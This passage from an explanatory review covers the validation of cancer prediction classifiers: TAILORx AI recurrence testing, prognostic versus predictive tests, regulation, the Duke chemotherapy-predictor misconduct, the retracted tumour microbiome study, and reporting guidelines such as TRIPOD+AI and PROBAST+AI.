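The 1,621 held-out patients had joined TAILORx through different research groups from the 2,808 training patients, which makes this a harder test than a random split. The model performed no worse on them, so it shows no sign of overfitting. The slides seem to have helped mainly to predict late recurrences. In cross-validation, the full model was significantly better than one without slides at predicting recurrences after five years, but not at predicting recurrences overall.

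ECOG-ACRIN's *A new AI-powered test offers more accurate prediction of breast cancer recurrence* (2026) announced the publication of the test in September 2026. The published version, IICM+, had a C-index of 0.735 for overall distant recurrence, against 0.578 for Oncotype DX, according to O'Sullivan's *AI tool helps predict risk of breast cancer recurrence* (2026). The C-index reported for Oncotype DX at the conference was 0.631 on the same number of test patients, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

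The researchers validated the model retrospectively, on stored samples from patients whose treatment was long finished, so it did not influence anyone's care. Only 43% of TAILORx participants had both a usable slide and RNA data, and their tumours were slightly larger on average than those of the other participants. Caris Life Sciences, the company that developed GPSai, sequenced both the training and the held-out samples, so the study does not show how the test would perform in another laboratory.

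The comparison may also have been biased against Oncotype DX, because its score had determined treatment in the trial. If, for example, 25% of women with high scores would have had a recurrence without chemotherapy, and chemotherapy reduced this to 15%, the score would appear to separate high-risk from low-risk women less well than it does. The new model learned from outcomes that included the effects of treatment, so it could allow for them.

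Even a perfect prediction of recurrence would not tell a doctor whom to treat. A test is prognostic if it predicts how patients will fare, and predictive if it identifies those who will benefit from a particular treatment. The following invented recurrence rates show the difference:

| Test | Risk group | Without chemotherapy | With chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic only | Low | 5% | 5% |
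| Prognostic only | High | 20% | 20% |
| Prognostic and predictive | Low | 5% | 5% |
| Prognostic and predictive | High | 20% | 12% |

Both tests rank patients equally well when nobody receives chemotherapy, but only the second supports giving it to the high-risk group. According to AACR, Sparano acknowledged that the study was not designed to predict benefit from chemotherapy or longer hormone therapy. O'Sullivan reports that the developers nevertheless suggest the new test could identify women with Oncotype DX scores up to 25 who might reconsider chemotherapy. Richard Reitherman, a radiologist not involved in the study, told Medical News Today that any change in practice would first require independent validation and evidence of better outcomes.

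TAILORx could provide some of that evidence without a new trial. Among women with scores of 11 to 25, researchers could check whether those the new model classifies as high risk did better if randomly assigned to chemotherapy. The answer might be imprecise because recurrences were uncommon in this group.

### What regulators require

Regulators can allow a test onto the market without proof of clinical utility. In the United States, a company can obtain 510(k) clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) describes one such clearance from October 2026. TumorSight Risk estimates the risk of breast cancer recurrence from MRI scans, pathology and clinical data, without gene expression. Patients in its high-risk category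 had a hazard ratio for recurrence of 2.81. This result is evidence about prognosis and does not show whether using the software improves care.

Many American gene expression tests are run only in the laboratory that developed them. These laboratories need certification under a federal law, CLIA, which covers the reliability of their measurements but not the clinical utility of their tests. An FDA rule would have phased in the agency's own review of these tests, but a federal court struck it down in March 2025.

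The European Union's 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostics requires manufacturers to show that what a test measures is linked to the disease, that the measurement is reliable, and that the results are clinically accurate. These requirements correspond to analytical and clinical validity, and do not include a randomised trial like OPTIMA.

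## Audits and retractions of published classifiers

Most published accuracies come from the researchers who built the classifier, and outsiders need a lot of time to check one from the raw data. In two well-known cases, the chemotherapy predictors in the Duke trials and a study of microbes in tumours, outsiders made this check and found that the data behind apparently accurate cancer predictors were wrong.

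### Chemotherapy predictors at Duke University

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke published a method for predicting whether a patient's cancer would respond to a given drug. They used the NCI-60, a panel of about 60 cancer cell lines on which laboratories have tested every common chemotherapy drug. For each drug, they took the most sensitive and most resistant cell lines, selected the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and fitted a regression model to those genes. They reported that the models also worked on patients, including patients from other groups' studies.

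Researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method, so two statisticians there tried to reproduce it. The published descriptions were too vague to follow, and the statisticians had to work out from the posted data what the Duke group had done. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, describe what they found. Most of the errors were simple:

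- The test set for doxorubicin supposedly had 23 samples sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant ones. The leukaemia study named as the source had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant patients, which suggested that someone had swapped the labels. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct. One appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant.
- The gene list for cisplatin was off by one row, so that each name belonged to a neighbouring gene in the data table. Shifting the list by a row matched 41 of its 45 entries. The other four were the ones the Duke group had singled out as biologically plausible, because they help to repair DNA. The software had not selected them, and the arrays did not even measure two of them.
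- For pemetrexed, the group had labelled the resistant cell lines as sensitive and the sensitive ones as resistant.
- A figure published for temozolomide was identical to the one for cisplatin.
- For cyclophosphamide, the published AUC in breast cancer patients was 0.943. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 when they tried to repeat the calculation.

Swapped labels are dangerous because the model then selects a drug for the patients least likely to benefit from it. A predictor that would have an AUC of 0.8 with correct labels has an AUC of 0.2 instead.

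The Duke group also combined the predictions for single drugs, since most patients receive several. For one combination of four drugs, Baggerly and Coombes worked out that the group had used the formula

$$P = P_1 + P_2 + P_3 + P_4 - P_1P_2P_3P_4$$

If four independent drugs each have a 50% chance of working, the group's formula gives 1.94, which cannot be a probability. The chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.5^4$, or 0.94. The group rescaled the formula's values, all of which were above 1, to fit between 0 and 1.

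When Baggerly and Coombes corrected the errors and applied the method to the NCI-60 data, its predictions were no better than chance.

### The trials and the retractions

In 2007 and 2008, Duke began three trials in which these predictors decided which drugs patients received. The enrolment figures come from the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), an official review that the head of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) had requested:

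| Cancer | Predictors | Patients enrolled | Patients planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early breast | Doxorubicin, docetaxel | 56 | 270 |
| Advanced lung | Cisplatin | 47 | 80 |
| Early lung | Pemetrexed, vinorelbine | 24 | 117 |

The group had little evidence from the relevant patients. It had tested the cisplatin predictor on ovarian cancers but not on lung tumours, and the pemetrexed predictor only on 17 lung cancer cell lines. In March 2008, Potti wrote in a grant application that it was probably premature to use the pemetrexed predictor to sort patients, although one of the trials was already doing so.

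Duke's scientific committee had approved the trials, apparently relying on the journals' decisions to publish the papers. A separate genomics institute then ran them outside the cancer centre's usual oversight. The Institute of Medicine also found undisclosed conflicts of interest, including patents on the tests and ties to companies that planned to sell them.

In October 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes's paper and questions from the NCI, Duke suspended the trials and asked two outside statisticians to review the predictors. During the review, Baggerly reported to Duke that all the validation samples in newly posted data had wrong labels. Duke's leaders did not tell the reviewers because they thought the report might bias them. The reviewers could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to repeat the work, but still judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed". The trials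 resumed in February 2010.

Duke suspended the three trials again in July 2010, after the NCI had asked for the original data. William Barry of Duke later found the source measurements of how ovarian cancer cell lines responded to cisplatin, and they differed from the values the NCI had received. The predictor was significantly associated with the altered values but not with the real ones. Duke ended two of the trials in November 2010 and the third in February 2011.

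The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) states that Potti altered datasets to make predictors look more accurate. In one file, he switched the recorded outcome for 46 of 89 samples, which could make a predictor that was right 48% of the time look perfect. The notice lists nine published papers with false data, all since retracted, and Retraction Watch's *It’s official* (2015) counts more than ten retractions in total. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. The findings do not establish which of the errors that Baggerly and Coombes found were deliberate.

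Requiring external validation would not have stopped these predictors, because the Duke group had already reported successful tests on independent patients. Such a test is convincing only if outsiders can trace the samples and labels to their source. Coauthors could not be relied on to notice the problems either. Duke surveyed 162 investigators who had worked on 40 papers with Potti, and none had called for a retraction before the university contacted them. The failure did not involve neural networks, but swapped labels would mislead any kind of classifier.

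### Microbes that revealed the cancer type

Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020) that nearly every cancer type has its own mix of microbes. They did not use gene expression, but they worked with TCGA samples, and the same kind of error could occur in an expression study. Their method had four steps:

1. Collect the sequencing reads that TCGA's software had not matched to the human genome.
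2. Compare these reads with about 60,000 microbial genomes, and count the matches for each of 1,993 genera.
3. Normalise the counts to remove differences between sequencing centres and other batches.
4. Train classifiers on the normalised values to recognise each cancer type.

Most of the classifiers had reported accuracies of 95% to 100%. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) re-examined the original data and found serious errors in counting and normalisation.

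Many of the unmatched reads were human, and many of the microbial genomes mistakenly contained stretches of human DNA. Because the database left out the human genome, the software assigned these human reads to microbes. In 156 bladder samples, the published count for *Streptococcus* averaged 560,000 reads per sample, whereas Gihawi and colleagues found an average of 36.

Some of the microbes most important to the classifiers had almost no reads even in the published data, so the inflated counts do not explain why the classifiers did so well. The top feature for adrenocortical carcinoma was Hepandensovirus, which infects shrimp. Its raw read count was zero in all but one of the 17,625 samples. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical samples had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had that value or a lower one. A classifier could therefore find 90% of the adrenocortical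 samples with a single cut-off on the normalised value, although none of them had any reads from the virus.

### How normalisation can write the label into the data

Gihawi and colleagues do not know exactly which step went wrong. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* points to the uneven spread of cancer types over sequencing centres. A simplified example shows how this could create a signal. Suppose the program uses all the genera together to estimate how far each centre's readings are shifted, then subtracts that shift from every value:

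$$y = x - b_{\text{centre}}$$

Here is what happens to a microbe that is absent from every sample:

| Cancer type | Centre | Value before | Estimated shift | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenocortical | A | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Adrenocortical | A | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Breast | B | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Breast | B | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The subtraction removes a real distortion when a microbe is present, but when the microbe is absent there is no distortion to remove, and the subtraction gives each sample a value that identifies its centre. If the centres handled different cancers, that value also indicates the cancer type.

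In TCGA, ten cancer types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from a centre at the University of North Carolina. The centre alone cannot explain the mark on adrenocortical carcinoma, because the other nine types would have received the same one. Chowdhury and Kamal found that each TCGA site code covers only one cancer type, so the program could have marked every type separately if it also corrected for the hospital that supplied each tumour.

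Gihawi and colleagues then tested how well a classifier could perform using only such marks. They selected 16,567 samples and 170 genera for which every raw count was zero, so the raw counts could not distinguish one cancer type from another. They replaced the zeros with the published normalised values, which were available for 66 of the genera, and ran the original classification code on the 12,803 primary tumours. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity was 94% and the median specificity was 90%. For 14 types, the classifier's AUC was at least as high as that of the classifier in the original paper.

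Cross-validation could not reveal the problem because the normalisation had added information about cancer type to the data before anyone split the samples into training and test sets. Groups that correct gene expression data for batch effects could easily check for this by adding an invented gene with the same value in every sample, running the correction, and testing whether that gene now predicts the cancer type.

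The original group defended its findings in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, a reanalysis with updated methods. *Nature* nevertheless retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), expert reviewers had found some of the conclusions "no longer supported". By then, other papers had cited the study 610 times. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Rob Knight, who led the research, called the retraction warranted but maintained that the major conclusions were true.

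Later work makes that hard to believe for most cancers. ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study, scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* describes a search of 5,734 TCGA samples from 25 cancer types by a team that included Steven Salzberg, one of Gihawi's coauthors. The researchers found no association with microbes for many of the types.

More than a dozen other studies had reused the faulty data. In one of them, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin predicted prognosis and drug response. When they repeated their analysis with an updated method, they could not reproduce their results, and they withdrew the paper in *Retraction Note*.

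### Hundreds of papers on the same few datasets

Shared data can also mislead researchers without any such scandal. *The use of gene expression datasets in feature selection research*, by Grisci, Feltes and colleagues, reviewed 1,284 papers on gene selection published from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 57% used at least one of 11 popular microarray datasets from 1999 to 2002, and 23% used only datasets from that list. Newer data were plentiful, because the main public archive grew rapidly over the same period.

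The two most popular datasets were the leukaemia and colon data in which Ambroise and McLachlan demonstrated selection bias in 2002. Forty per cent of the papers used the 72 leukaemia samples, and 32%, or about 410 papers, used the 62 colon samples. Misclassifying one colon sample lowers accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and six of the colon samples have doubtful labels. When hundreds of groups try new methods on the same 62 samples and publish the ones that score well, some methods will outperform others by luck.

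Other popular datasets also have flaws. In a prostate cancer dataset that 23% of the papers used, the two classes are almost equal in the training set but split 26% to 74% in the test set. The microarray readings also differ almost tenfold between the two sets. In a lung cancer dataset, the classes are split evenly in the training set but 90% to 10% in the test set, and a single gene is enough to classify every training sample correctly. The dataset compares lung adenocarcinoma with mesothelioma, which arise in different tissues, so one marker gene may well separate them, although Grisci and colleagues consider this biologically implausible. The more likely problem is that the task is too easy to show which method is better.

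It is also often hard to tell which data a paper used. In the review's detailed results, 32% of the papers cited an intermediate paper instead of the original study, and only 5.1% lacked a proper reference altogether. The review's abstract overstates this by saying that 32% did not cite their data sources. Indirect citation was more common in papers from IEEE Xplore, a computing and engineering library (39%), than in those from the biomedical database PubMed (16%).

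TCGA is much larger and better documented than these early datasets, but most deep learning classifiers depend on it in a similar way. An error in a widely shared version of its data could therefore affect many papers, as the faulty microbiome data did.

### How many studies test on outside patients

A recent review counted external tests for one kind of classifier, the support vector machine. Mohamadi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Machine Models for Cancer Detection and Related Clinical Applications*, covered 75 studies, 60 of which used molecular data such as gene expression or proteins:

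| Type of validation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Internal only | 60 |
| Internal and external | 8 |
| External only | 4 |
| None | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Twelve of the 75 studies (16%) included an external test. The reviewers rated 72 studies at high risk of bias and the other three at unclear risk. Common reasons included small samples, gene selection or tuning outside the cross-validation loop, little attention to calibration, and no independent validation. The review did not cover neural networks, for which the share with external tests could be different.

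*Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms*, a review of cancer models, rejected 252 of 636 full papers because they had no external validation. The other 60% did not necessarily have it, since the reviewers rejected another 274 papers for not assessing clinical utility. They had already discarded 587 papers whose abstracts mentioned only internal tests. They also excluded models based on genetic or other molecular data, so the figures do not cover gene expression classifiers.

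### What the guidelines ask for

Two recent guidelines are meant to improve such studies. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. Among other things, authors should state where the data came from, which patients they included, how they dealt with missing values, why the sample was large enough and how they separated training from testing. They should also report calibration, performance in different patient groups, and whether others can obtain the data and code.

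PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging whether researchers developed and tested a prediction model well. Reviewers answer questions about the participants, the predictors (here the gene levels), the outcome and the analysis. They rate a model's development separately from its evaluation, because a badly built model can still receive a fair test. Reporting guidelines serve a different purpose, since a paper can report every detail of a biased study.

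CUP-AI-Dx, the convolutional network that Zhao and colleagues built to find a tumour's origin, shows why the result under review matters. The main questions have different answers for its cross-validation and for its tests at two hospitals:

| Question | Cross-validation (98.54%) | Hospital tests (86.96% and 72.46%) |
|---|---|---|
| Do the samples resemble those of future patients? | No, they came from research collections | Partly, they were preserved clinical samples but of known origin |
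| Can a clinic prepare the input for one patient? | Yes, the method scales each sample by itself | Yes |
| Is the correct answer reliable? | Mostly | Mostly, but pancreatic and bile duct cancers are hard to tell apart |
| Did gene selection leave out the test samples? | No | Yes |
| Were the test samples independent of the training data? | Probably not, because of duplicate tumours | Yes |
| Were there enough samples? | Yes, 18,217 | No, 23 and 69 |

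None of these accuracies measures calibration or shows how the network performs in different groups of patients.

The hospital results are the better guide to clinical use, even though they come from only 92 samples and a strict reviewer might rate both sets of results at high risk of bias. Duplicate tumours and early gene selection tend to inflate accuracy, whereas a small sample only makes the estimate less precise.

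### What a high-risk rating means

Ratings also depend on the rules reviewers adopt. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, the lack of an external test alone put a study at high risk. The reviewers acknowledged this problem and also reported results without that rule. *Radiomics-Based AI for Predicting Neoadjuvant Immunochemotherapy Pathological Response*, a review of 23 studies of lung cancer scans, used PROBAST+AI and rated only two studies at high risk for development and seven for evaluation. Mohamadi and colleagues, using the older PROBAST, rated 72 of 75 studies at high risk. The scan studies may have been better, or their reviewers may have been more lenient.

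Missing information is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that a model is wrong. Zhao and colleagues, for example, may have removed duplicate tumours without reporting it. Even a confirmed fault may have little effect, as with early gene selection on TCGA, where classifiers also do well without early selection.

The Duke and microbiome cases are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often published classifiers are wrong. Outsiders examined the Duke predictors because they hoped to use them, and the microbiome study because some of the microbes it reported made no sense in human tumours. A less prominent classifier with a believable gene list could contain similar errors that nobody has looked for.

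Baggerly and Coombes cite a broader check by Ioannidis and colleagues, who examined 18 papers in *Nature Genetics* and found ten whose results nobody could have reproduced, even in principle. Some of those results may still have been right, so the check doesn't measure how many were wrong. To estimate how many classifiers fail, auditors would have to draw a random sample of published ones, obtain the data and code, rerun each analysis and test each model on new patients. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would extend at most about ten percentage points either way. Auditors would also have to count classifiers whose authors refused to share data or code, because leaving them out could make the failure rate look too low.
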